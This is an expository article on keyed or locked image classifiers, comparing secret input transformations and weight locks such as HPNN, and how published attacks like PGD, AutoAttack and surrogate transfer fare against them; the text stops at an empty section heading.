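# Adversarial Robustness of Keyed and Encrypted Models

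## What a keyed model is and what its attackers can do

A keyed model, or locked model, is a machine-learning model that works properly only for someone who holds a secret key. Most published examples are image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Such a classifier labels nearly every picture correctly with the right key, but should do little better than guessing with a wrong key or none.

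Researchers developed keyed models for two purposes. Some wanted protection against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets them wrong. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) noted that most attacks differentiate through the model, and proposed adding a secret step to obstruct this. Others wanted to protect the model as property. A stolen file of weights (the numbers that training produces) normally works as well as the original, and a watermark only helps the owner prove the theft afterwards, whereas a lock is meant to make the file useless without the key. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) still describes locking as a small family of methods alongside watermarking.

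### Two separate conditions

Write the model as $f(x, k)$, where $x$ is the input and $k$ the key, and let $k^*$ be the correct key. The lock condition is about ordinary pictures $x$ with true labels $y$:

$$\Pr[f(x,k^*)=y] \text{ is high, and } \Pr[f(x,k)=y] \text{ is low for } k \neq k^*.$$

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses two error thresholds. The model's error must stay below a small constant with the key and above a much larger one without it. The paper leaves the larger constant to the designer, which seems right, since what counts as low accuracy depends on the task. A ten-way classifier that guesses at random is still correct 10% of the time.

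Robustness is about altered pictures, and it holds the key fixed at its correct value:

$$f(x+d,\,k^*)=y \quad \text{for every } d \text{ with } \|d\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Neither condition implies the other. If $f$ returns the output of an ordinary classifier $h(x)$ when $k=k^*$ and a random label otherwise, the lock is perfect, but with the correct key $f$ is exactly as easy to fool as $h$. If $f$ instead ignores $k$ and returns the output of a classifier trained to resist perturbations, it is robust, but anybody can use it. Real schemes are less clear-cut than these examples, and designers of input keys argue that secrecy itself provides robustness. But low accuracy under a wrong key is not, on its own, evidence about adversarial robustness.

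Another fault of the toy lock is that it is an if-statement, so anyone who holds the code can delete it. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) tests this directly. Its scheme, KeyObf, checks the user's credentials and also feeds the key into a correction that the network needs to compute properly. When the experimenters bypassed the check, a version with only the check ran normally, but the full version could not make the correction. Against someone who holds the files, a key is a lock in the sense used here only if the network's computation depends on it.

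### Where the key sits

Designers have put the key in three places.

- An *input key* sets a secret transformation $g$ of every input before the model sees it, so that $f(x,k)=h(g(x,k))$.
- A *weight lock* uses the key to restore or correct the weights or the hidden activations (the intermediate values inside the network), often inside protected hardware.
- A *trigger lock* takes as its key a pattern or phrase in the input itself, such as a patch of pixels.

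Some schemes meet the lock condition much better than others. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) compares the accuracy of models with input keys on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. A scheme that inverts a secret selection of pixel values scored 93.41% with the correct key, 12.50% with a wrong key and 12.17% on untransformed pictures. A scheme that encrypts the selected values scored 92.29%, 18.45% and 37.06% respectively, so a thief who ignores the key can still classify more than a third of the pictures correctly. The wrong-key figures are averages over 100 random keys, so they slightly understate the accuracy available to an attacker, who will use the best key they can find.

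Training can also fail to make a network depend on its key. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) multiplies a secret signal into a network's hidden activations. One CIFAR-10 network scored 81.8% with no key, 90.4% with the correct key and 90.1% with a wrong key, so the wrong key worked almost as well as the correct one. Yan had trained that network only on examples with the correct key. He attributes the result to "key absorption", in which later layers learn to ignore the signal. To prevent this, he penalises good answers under wrong keys during training.

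Trigger locks build that penalty in from the start. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a mix of pictures with a device-specific pattern and true labels, and plain pictures with random *incorrect* labels. Its accuracy was 94.13% with the pattern and 6.02% without it. The second figure is below the 10% expected from guessing, which means that the locked network has learned to avoid the right answer, and the features needed to find that answer are still somewhere in the weights.

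### Why this is not encryption in the usual sense

The phrase "encrypted model" often refers to other kinds of protection. With encrypted storage, the weight file is unreadable on disk, but the machine has to decrypt it and then runs the original model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, count this decryption as a weakness because it is slow and allows side-channel attacks, which read secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Li, Zhao and colleagues judge its overhead so high that it is barely usable for AI models. A trusted execution environment hides the computation physically, in a protected area of a processor that the rest of the device cannot read.

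All of these hide a computation but leave its function essentially unchanged. When the owner decrypts the result of a homomorphic computation, they get the label the plain model would have given, so a perturbed picture that fools the plain model also fools the encrypted one. A keyed model's function, by contrast, depends on $k$, and any claim that a key improves robustness has to rest on that dependence.

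The two kinds of protection can also be combined. Wang and colleagues treat the protected hardware as the place to store a key, and the lock as the protection that remains once a copy of the model has left the hardware.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An attack needs a limit on $d$, or the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The most common limit uses the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Under this limit, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$ (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and the customary $\varepsilon = 8/255$ allows eight steps up or down. The L2 norm instead measures the total size of the change, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020),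 a public leaderboard of defences, sets the limits at 8/255 (L-infinity) and 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 (L-infinity) for the larger pictures of ImageNet.

The two norms allow different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. But the L2 limit allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range if no other value changes.

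*Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly under every permitted $d$. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run attacks and measure the share of pictures the model still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors. *Clean accuracy* is the share labeled correctly before any attack.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. It repeats three steps:

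1. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the model's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse).
2. Move every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved beyond the limit.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^t,k),y)\big).$$

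For a keyed model, the formula contains the key $k$. An attacker who lacks the correct key $k^*$ has to use something else in its place, and therefore computes the gradient of a different function.

PGD is a strong attack when gradients are informative. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But gradients can mislead, as Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a constant changes none of its decisions, yet it can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was rounded to zero at almost every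 pixel, and PGD failed to find the model's adversarial examples until they scaled the scores down. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients, or gradient masking.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed to fool the model with. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. A third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the last uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues also call for an *adaptive attack*, which is designed for the particular defence under test.

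The gradient-free component is the Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, *Square Attack*, 2019). It changes the pixels in a randomly placed square by the maximum allowed amount, queries the model for its scores, and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. Because it uses no gradients, masking them does not stop it. If the model returns only a label, an attacker can still use the Boundary Attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which walks at random along the boundary between right and wrong answers, looking for points closer to the original image. Both are query attacks, which need only the model's outputs.

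A *transfer attack* doesn't even need that. The attacker trains a stand-in, called a surrogate, runs PGD on it, and sends the result to the target. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) explains that adversarial examples often carry over between networks trained on similar data, even when their structures are very different.

The best unkeyed defence against these attacks is adversarial training, which trains the model on pictures already altered by PGD, but it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit. The most robust had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean pictures. Much of the interest in input keys comes from the hope that a key could provide robustness without that loss.

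### Four attackers

What an attacker can do to a keyed model depends mostly on whether they have the weights and whether they have *oracle access*. Oracle access is the ability to send inputs to a working, correctly keyed copy and see its outputs.

| Attacker | Can compute | Cannot compute directly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights without the key | $f(x,k)$ and its exact gradients for any guessed $k$; with labelled pictures, the accuracy of each guess; retrained versions of the locked model | $f(x,k^*)$ or its gradients |
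| Oracle access only | $f(x,k^*)$, one query at a time; estimated gradients; a training set for a surrogate | Exact gradients of the target; outputs under other keys |
| Both | All of the above, and the mismatch between $f(x,k)$ and $f(x,k^*)$ on the same input | Exact gradients under $k^*$, until they recover the key |
| Neither, with a surrogate | Exact gradients of the surrogate | Any output of the target |

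An attacker with both the weights and an oracle is at least as well off as one with either alone, and every attacker in the table can fall back on a surrogate. Ranking the weights against the oracle is harder, because the weights give exact gradients but of the wrong function, while access to the right function through an oracle is slow and approximate. Estimating a gradient by nudging the values of a CIFAR-10 picture one at a time takes 3,073 queries, which is why query attacks tend to use random search instead.

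Designers choose different rows but often give them the same name. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, give their attacker the weights and the algorithm but not the key, and call this white-box. In *RobustBench*, the white-box attacker knows the model completely. Robust accuracies from the two settings are therefore not comparable, even at the same $\varepsilon$.

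"Black-box" is also an unreliable label, because papers use it for different kinds of access. Taran and colleagues give their attacker oracle access, meaning the attacker can see the classifier's output for any input. In AprilPyone and Kiya's black-box tests, the attacker queries the model under the attacker's own key and never sees an output under the correct one. Yet in one of the two deployments they propose, the provider keeps the key and scrambles each incoming picture before classifying it, so ordinary users routinely see outputs under the correct key.

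Weight locks usually face an attacker who has only the weights, or one who has both the weights and a working device. Wang and colleagues assume a thief who has the locked weights, the architecture and a limited amount of suitable data, and who can retrain the model but has no working device. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, assume a customer who downloads the weights and also owns a licensed chip. The customer can run any input through the chip but cannot read the key from its tamper-proof memory. This assumption looks more realistic for a product on general sale, since every buyer has that access.

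Attackers also differ in whether they want to fool the model, use it without paying, recover the key, or copy the model (*model extraction*). Achieving one aim can help with another. Li and colleagues point out that someone who recovers the key can prepare adversarial examples on a local copy and then use them on a remote system that runs the same network. The definition of *attack success rate*, the usual score, depends on the study. AprilPyone and Kiya count an attack as a success only if the model was right before the perturbation and wrong after it.

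### What may stay secret

*Sitatapatra* (2019), an early design for keyed networks, restates the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. An evaluation should therefore assume that all four attackers know how the defence works.

The rule permits a secret, but Carlini and colleagues ask that it be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Their counterexample is a classifier that adds one fixed random vector to its outputs. Anyone who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

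Replacing the key is awkward for many keyed models. A cipher can get a new key instantly from a random-number generator, whereas AprilPyone and Kiya retrain the network to replace theirs. *LLA* avoids retraining by adding its lock after training. *Sitatapatra* points out that a separate key for every unit is impractical in products that sell for a few dollars. If units share a key, a leak affects all of them.

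Extraction is the harder test, and the number of possible keys is a poor guide to how well a model resists it. A 4 × 4 block of a colour picture holds 48 values, so an input key that shuffles them has 48! settings, roughly $10^{61}$, which is far too many to try. But that number matters only if an attacker can't tell when a guess is partly right. If an attacker can test each bit of an $n$-bit key separately, the search shrinks from $2^n$ guesses to at most $2n$. A good cipher doesn't reveal that a guess is partly right, but a model key may, and Wang and colleagues say that their "key" is not cryptographic. In *LLA*, Li and colleagues warn that, without further precautions, an attacker could find the few neurons that matter most, unscramble only those, and regain most of the model's performance. *Key fidelity*, the share of the key that an attacker recovers correctly, can therefore be low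 while the stolen model works nearly as well as the original.

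## The case for secret input transformations

An attacker who wants a useful gradient has to know what the network receives when the picture is $x$, and how that changes when a pixel changes. In a model with an input key, $f(x,k)=h(g(x,k))$, the chain rule splits the gradient that PGD needs into those two parts:

$$\nabla_x L = J_g(x,k)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(h(z),y), \qquad z=g(x,k).$$

Here $z$ is the transformed image, and the Jacobian $J_g$ gives the rate at which each value of $z$ changes with each pixel of $x$. An attacker who has the network $h$ can differentiate it at any point. But without the key, they don't know which point corresponds to their image, or how to change the pixels to produce a useful change in $z$.

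This argument holds even if adversarial examples exist. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, distinguish two ways a classifier can be robust in practice: small changes may not alter its decisions, or finding a change that does may take too much computation. Adversarial training is meant to provide the first kind of robustness, and input keys the second. Cryptography also relies on limits to an attacker's computation, since an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) showed that the same kind of hardness can protect a classifier in principle. But its construction modifies the learning problem, and the paper leaves open whether natural tasks such as image classification allow this protection, so the case for keyed image classifiers rests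 on experiments.

Designers of input keys also had to explain why their defences should succeed where similar ones had failed. Many earlier defences cleaned each picture before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression. Attackers broke most of them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real cleaning step forwards but often computes gradients as if that step left the picture unchanged. This approximation works because a cleaned picture looks much like the original, but AprilPyone and Kiya point out that a picture scrambled with a key does not. Rusu and colleagues note that BPDA also has to run the real step forwards, which an attacker cannot do without the key.

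### Scrambling the whole picture

In 2018, Taran and colleagues tested one of the simplest possible input keys, a single random order for the pixels. The defender rearranges every image into that order before training and before classification. They say this gives the defender an "information advantage" over the attacker, which they think other defences don't provide.

Taran and colleagues set several conditions for the secret transformation. It must not depend on the training data, or an attacker might learn it from that data. The key should be at least as unpredictable as the image, and each device, such as a self-driving car, should have its own key. The attacker must also never see the transformed image, because comparing it with the original would reveal the key. Taran and colleagues prefer, but do not require, a transformation without usable gradients. A permutation has usable gradients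 because its Jacobian $J_g$ is a matrix of zeros and ones, so all of its protection has to come from keeping the order secret.

Their first results were encouraging. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, attacks raised the error of undefended networks to 92–100%. With the permutation, error under attack was 9–18%, and error on clean digits rose from 1% to at most 3%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, error under attack fell to 12–27.5%, and clean error rose by three or four points. These figures come from 1,000 test pictures and two gradient attacks. One takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient, and the other, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Taran and colleagues assumed that the attacker could observe the classifier's outputs, but they left attacks that use only those outputs to future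 work.

The permutation did much worse on more complex images. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, tried it on CIFAR-10, where it raised their network's clean error from 21% to 47%. They attribute this to the permutation, which "destroys local correlations". A convolutional network finds edges and textures by sliding small filters over neighbouring pixels, and after a global shuffle those pixels are unrelated. Combining 25 networks, each with its own permutation, only brought the error down to 39%. When AprilPyone and Kiya repeated the test with stronger networks, the permutation reduced accuracy from 95.45% to 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.70% to 9.99% on ImageNet.

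Taran and colleagues also proposed a gentler scramble that uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG, to express the picture as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. They then used the key to reverse the signs of some of the waves. Reversing signs across the whole range did as much damage as the permutation, but reversing them in only one of three bands, and never in the coarsest waves, did almost none. When the votes of 15 networks using this method were combined, the CIFAR-10 error was 19.2% on clean pictures and between 20.9% and 23.3% under the Carlini–Wagner attacks.

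They also noticed a difficulty that affects every later design. A scramble that preserves local structure makes the network easier to train, but they said it also makes the data more vulnerable to attack. An input key has to destroy enough structure to mislead the attacker while leaving enough for the classifier, and there may be no setting that does both.

### Scrambling inside small blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya looked for that setting by keeping the scramble local. They first did so in May 2020 with shuffling alone, and added two more operations in October. The procedure is the same for all three:

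1. Cut the picture into square blocks of $M \times M$ pixels.
2. Write out the values of each block in a row. A colour block has $n = 3M^2$ of them.
3. Apply one keyed operation to the row, using the same key for every block.
4. Fold each row back into a block and return it to its original place.

The provider trains an ordinary network on pictures transformed in this way, and transforms every later input with the same key. The operation in step 3 can be any of these:

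- *Pixel shuffling* puts the $n$ values in a secret order. It can move a value from one colour channel to another.
- *Bit flipping* replaces the value $p$ by $255-p$ at a secret half of the positions, as in a photographic negative.
- *FFX encryption* applies a format-preserving cipher, whose output has the same form as its input, to a secret half of the positions. It turns each value from 0 to 255 into a number from 0 to 999, and the provider then rescales the picture.

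For example, a grey $2 \times 2$ block with 200 and 190 in the top row and 60 and 50 in the bottom row becomes the row of values (200, 190, 60, 50). A shuffling key of (3, 1, 4, 2) takes the third value first, then the first, fourth and second, giving (60, 200, 50, 190). A flipping key that selects the first and last positions gives (55, 190, 60, 205). If the cipher turns 200 into 731 and 50 into 18, encrypting the same two positions gives (731, 190, 60, 18) before rescaling.

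The same block shows how a wrong key weakens an attack. Suppose the network would be more likely to err if the first two shuffled values went up and the last two went down. With the correct key, the attacker would raise pixels 3 and 1 and lower pixels 4 and 2. An attacker who guesses (2, 1, 4, 3) instead raises pixels 2 and 1 and lowers pixels 4 and 3. When the real model shuffles the altered block with the correct key, the second and third values move as the attacker intended, but the first and fourth move the opposite way. If the slopes are equal in size, the effects of the four changes cancel out. The example also overstates what the attacker knows, because an attacker with the wrong key would have computed the slopes on a wrongly shuffled block. With bit flipping, a wrong guess about a position exactly reverses the intended change to that pixel.

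This shuffle hurts the network's performance much less than a global permutation does, because the blocks stay in place and every block is changed in the same way. A first layer that read one whole block at a time could cancel the shuffle completely by reordering its weights. In the thesis *A Study on Defense Against Adversarial Examples and Unauthorized Access*, Maung Maung (2022), cited earlier as AprilPyone, plotted neighbouring pixel values in a transformed picture of a dog and found that all three operations preserve some correlation between them, with encryption preserving the least. Maung Maung also treats the 2018 permutation as a special case of shuffling, with a single block as large as the picture.

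The number of keys depends on $n$. Shuffling allows $n!$ orders, while flipping and encryption allow

$$\binom{n}{n/2}=\frac{n!}{(n/2)!\,(n/2)!}$$

choices of half the positions. A $2 \times 2$ colour block has 12 values, and so $12! = 479{,}001{,}600$ shuffles, but only 924 patterns for flipping or encryption. Anyone with the weights could try all 924. At $M=4$ there are about $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ patterns, still far fewer than the $10^{61}$ or so shuffles. The cipher's password would add to this count, but AprilPyone and Kiya let their attacker use any password, on the grounds that it makes no difference. That is a strange property for a cipher, and it suggests that the network makes little use of the encrypted values.

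### The results of 2020

In *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) tested only shuffling, on CIFAR-10. With $M=4$, the model scored 91.55% on clean images. They attacked it with ordinary PGD and with a version adapted to the defence, which shuffles the image with a random key, runs PGD on the result and then undoes the shuffle. At 8/255, the strongest adapted attack left 89.66% accuracy and one of the ordinary PGD runs left 89.17%, so this adaptation gained the attacker nothing. At 32/255, four times the usual limit, the adapted attack reduced accuracy to 61.60%.

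The October paper covered all three operations and a range of block sizes. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results under PGD at 8/255, with the attacker using their own key. In each cell, the first number is clean accuracy and the second is the attack success rate on 1,000 correctly classified images, both in percent.

| Block size | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
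| $M=2$ | 94.45 / 9.80 | 95.32 / 9.62 | 93.67 / 1.77 |
| $M=4$ | 91.84 / 3.30 | 93.41 / 4.64 | 92.30 / 1.96 |
| $M=8$ | 85.12 / 4.00 | 91.54 / 84.34 | 91.99 / 1.41 |
| $M=16$ | 76.22 / 3.42 | 92.68 / 98.98 | 91.38 / 1.60 |

AprilPyone and Kiya chose $M=4$ as the best compromise, and their main results are for encryption with that block size. Over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, the model scored 92.30% on clean pictures and 91.48% under PGD. Fast adversarial training, which reduces computation by altering the training pictures with a single gradient step, scored 83.80% and 46.44%. On ImageNet, the encrypted model scored 72.18% on clean pictures and 71.43% under attack, slightly below the 73.70% clean accuracy of an unprotected network. They presented this as the first defence to bring robust accuracy close to ordinary accuracy on both datasets.

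These figures would be extraordinary if they held up, since even the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models now reach a robust accuracy of only about 75%. But the comparison has weaknesses. When Maung Maung reran the PGD test on encryption for the thesis, accuracy under attack was lower, at 88.73% on CIFAR-10 and 67.94% on ImageNet. The thesis gives 11.61% for fast adversarial training on ImageNet, but that model was trained for perturbations of 4/255 and attacked at 8/255.

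More importantly, PGD had the exact gradient of the adversarially trained network but only a guessed key for the encrypted one. A designer of input keys can answer that the key is meant to be secret, and that ciphers aren't tested by giving the attacker the key. That seems fair if the attacks are the best anyone can make without the key. The Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate of less than 1% against every shuffled or encrypted model, for instance, is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary of the model the attacker can compute, and such a change will rarely cross the boundary of a somewhat different model.

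### Why bit flipping failed with larger blocks

Bit flipping has more than $10^{229}$ possible keys at $M=16$, yet PGD with a guessed key fooled the model on 98.98% of the pictures. At $M=8$, the same attack succeeded on 84.34%.

The accuracy of these models under a wrong key largely explains this. Maung Maung tried 1,000 random keys on flipping models of nearly the same design and found an average accuracy of 12.67% at $M=4$, 71.35% at $M=8$ and 88.27% at $M=16$. At $M=16$, the correct key gave 92.68% and untransformed images gave 89.00%. The network had learned to recognise objects almost regardless of which values were flipped, much like the "key absorption" that Yan later found in *SpanKey*. When $f(x,k)$ behaves nearly the same for every $k$, the gradient under a guessed key is close to the gradient under the correct one, so the attacker does not need the correct key.

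Neither the paper nor the thesis explains why larger blocks have this effect, but the reason may be that a convolutional network uses sliding filters. With $4 \times 4$ blocks, the pattern of flips repeats every four pixels across the 64 blocks of a CIFAR-10 picture, and the network can learn it as a fixed texture. At $M=16$ there are only four blocks, and a small filter passes over up to 256 different local patterns within each one, too many to adapt to separately. Training would then favour features that still work under flipping in general, and those would also work under a wrong key.

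This account explains encryption less well. In Maung Maung's tests, encrypted models at $M=16$ still reached 72.91% accuracy with a wrong key, yet PGD had succeeded on only 1.60% of pictures. The cipher itself may have stopped the attack. Raising a pixel by one step gives the network an unrelated number, so PGD has no gradient to follow at the encrypted positions. In that case, some of the apparent robustness would come from obfuscated gradients rather than the secrecy of the key.

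### Attacks adapted to the key

AprilPyone and Kiya knew that adaptive attacks had broken most earlier defences, and they designed three adaptive attacks of their own, all against the $M=4$ models on CIFAR-10.

The first combined a guessed key with the inverse transformation, as in their May paper, but now the attacker searched for a good key. The search started from a random key, swapped two of its entries, and kept the swap if the model became more accurate on a batch of 128 pictures. It went through all the pairs ten times. Against bit flipping, PGD with the resulting key succeeded on 77.76% of pictures, and perturbing the transformed picture and then inverting it succeeded on 78.22%. Against shuffling, both versions succeeded on less than 4%. Against encryption, PGD with the estimated key succeeded on 3.27%, and AprilPyone and Kiya gave no figure for the inverse version because it distorted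 the pictures too visibly.

So bit flipping failed even at its recommended block size. AprilPyone and Kiya replied that the search needs the model's weights, and that a key found for one model is useless against another. But their threat model includes an attacker who has stolen the weights, and such an attacker may only want to attack one model.

The low figures for the other two operations also depend on how good the key search was. For the thesis, Maung Maung compared three ways of choosing the swaps. Against the same type of bit-flipping model, PGD with the resulting keys succeeded on 3.80%, 28.73% and 77.76% of pictures. Testing only the first would have made flipping look safe. AprilPyone and Kiya also tried random guessing, but one version of that test was very weak because the attacker stopped at the first key with which the model labelled a single picture correctly. Wrong keys give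 the right label between 12% and 20% of the time for these models, so this search would usually end within about ten guesses, with a key no better than any other.

In the second test, the attacker added up the gradients from 30 different keys at each step of PGD. The attack succeeded on 1.70% of pictures against shuffling, 1.58% against flipping and 5.24% against encryption. The method comes from work on defences that make a fresh random choice for every input, where an attacker needs the average over many choices. An input key stays fixed, and the network has trained with only that key, so there is little reason to expect the average gradient under 30 wrong keys to be close to the gradient under the right one.

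For the third, the attacker trained a surrogate from scratch with a different key and transferred adversarial examples from it. The success rates were 5.07%, 1.49% and 6.41% in the same order. This is the most favourable result for the defence, because a surrogate trained with its own key is a working classifier with meaningful gradients. Transfer between ordinary networks is often much more successful, so changing the key seems to change which perturbations work. But the paper used only one surrogate for each operation, and Maung Maung concedes that a surrogate with a key closer to the correct one might do better.

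The thesis states two further limits. The transformed images must stay secret because an attacker might recover the key from them. The defence also has no information advantage over someone who can query the working model.

None of the three tests involved trying to learn a replacement for the secret step. Taran and colleagues ruled out such a "bypass" in 2018, arguing that the attacker could not see the system's internal results. That argument is much weaker for AprilPyone and Kiya, whose attacker holds the weights. In 2022, Rusu and colleagues trained a bypass that cut the robust accuracy of block-wise pixel shuffling on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

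## The case for locking the weights

Rusu and colleagues could train their bypass because they had a working network and lacked only the secret step in front of it. A weight lock puts the secret inside the network, so a stolen file doesn't work without the key. The argument for locking is that an attacker without the key has no useful gradients and can only send inputs to a working copy and look at the outputs. This argument doesn't require the unlocked model to resist adversarial examples.

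### Reducing attackers to queries

Schlögl and Böhme (2020) make this argument most plainly, though for a related kind of protection. In *eNNclave*, they run the last layers of a network inside a trusted execution environment, without a keyed lock. They warn that publishing a model's parameters makes several known attacks easier. They describe turning white-box access into black-box access as a "reasonably effective defense", since the attacker can then query the model but learns only its outputs.

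Schlögl and Böhme give the example of a company that installs face recognition on its employees' laptops. A thief who can read the parameters can compute a picture that gets past the login, or reconstruct rough images of the employees' faces. If the sensitive parameters stay hidden, the thief can only try one picture after another. Schlögl and Böhme also cite a measurement of an attack that guesses whether a person's data was used in training. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 66% when attackers could see only the final label. Because this is an attack on privacy, the result is only weak evidence about how well restricted access protects against perturbed inputs.

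Researchers who work on keyed locks give the same reason. In their 2024 study of logic locking, Li and colleagues list both piracy and adversarial examples among the dangers of a leaked model. *LLA* defines the adversary as someone who wants either to use the model without permission or to launch a white-box attack on it. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) points out that when a language model runs on a user's own device, a local attacker can inspect code, parameters, memory and activations that a cloud service would never expose.

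Locking the weights can make an attack much more laborious. PGD gets a full gradient from one backward pass through the network, but an attacker who can only query the model might need 3,073 queries to estimate each gradient, or 122,920 queries for 40 steps on a single CIFAR-10 image. More efficient query attacks need far fewer, but they still require a working copy of the model and time to query it.

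Keeping the key secret can make the perturbations that fool the correctly keyed model harder to find, but it doesn't change which perturbations those are. This works only if the locked file is of little help in building a surrogate, the key stays secret, and attackers can't query the model freely.

The last condition is easy to overlook. A cloud provider can count queries, charge for them and block a suspicious account. Schlögl and Böhme point out that once a model runs on the customer's machine, its owner can no longer meter its use unless the protected hardware keeps a counter. Without one, someone who buys a device with a locked model in it can query it repeatedly for the price of the electricity. This kind of lock restricts the attacker to querying the model again, but with fewer limits than a customer of an online service would face.

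### HPNN: a key that flips signs

The first well-known weight lock is the hardware-protected neural network, or HPNN. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposes that an owner publish the locked model on an open sharing platform. Anyone can download it, but only a customer whose chip contains the key can run it properly.

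A neuron normally computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $Ax+b$, called the pre-activation, and passes it through an activation function. HPNN gives some of the neurons a key bit $K$, which is 0 or 1, and computes

$$z = (-1)^K (Ax+b).$$

If a neuron's key bit is 1, the chip reverses the sign of the neuron's sum. The usual activation function, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron with the wrong sign is active when it should be inactive, and vice versa. The owner fixes the key before training, and the network learns weights that suit that key.

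A network with two hidden ReLU neurons decides which of two pixels is brighter. It answers "left" if the first neuron has the larger output and "right" if the second does. The correct key is $(0,1)$, and training has given both neurons the same stored weights, $A=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$. Each neuron therefore computes $x_1-x_2$, and the 1 in the key flips the sign of the second neuron's value before the ReLU. For the picture $(3,1)$, the correct key gives "left", the key $(1,0)$ gives "right", and the keys $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each produce a tie.

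| Key | Pre-activations $z$ | After ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$, correct | $(2,-2)$ | $(2,0)$ | Left, which is right |
| $(0,0)$ | $(2,2)$ | $(2,2)$ | Tie |
| $(1,1)$ | $(-2,-2)$ | $(0,0)$ | Tie |
| $(1,0)$ | $(-2,2)$ | $(0,2)$ | Right, which is wrong |

The stored weights of the two neurons are identical, so the file doesn't show which neuron stands for which side. With one bit wrong, the two outputs are equal for every picture and the network can only guess. With both bits wrong, it gives the wrong answer every time, and PGD run on it would push each pixel in the direction that makes the real model more certain. A thief with a few labelled pictures would notice this and swap the answers. In a network with hundreds of key bits, wrong bits are unlikely to reverse every answer in this way.

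The formula also shows how robust the model is with the correct key. Write $s=(-1)^K$, and let $A'=sA$ and $b'=sb$, so that $z=A'x+b'$. Because $s^2=1$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the stored weights,

$$A \leftarrow A-\eta\, s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A'}, \quad\text{becomes}\quad A' \leftarrow A'-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A'}$$

when both sides are multiplied by $s$. That is ordinary training of an ordinary layer. The starting weights are normally as likely to be negative as positive, so for a fully connected layer the key leaves no trace in the function that the network learns. With the correct key, such an HPNN model should be exactly as easy to fool as a network without a lock.

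The equivalence can fail in a convolutional layer, where many neurons share one filter. If the key gives those neurons different signs, no single ordinary filter can produce the same outputs, so training with the key is not equivalent to ordinary training. *RBNN* (2021), which describes a different lock for small networks, notes that HPNN's owner must know the key during training. In a fully connected layer, the owner could instead train normally and change the signs afterwards.

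### How well HPNN locks

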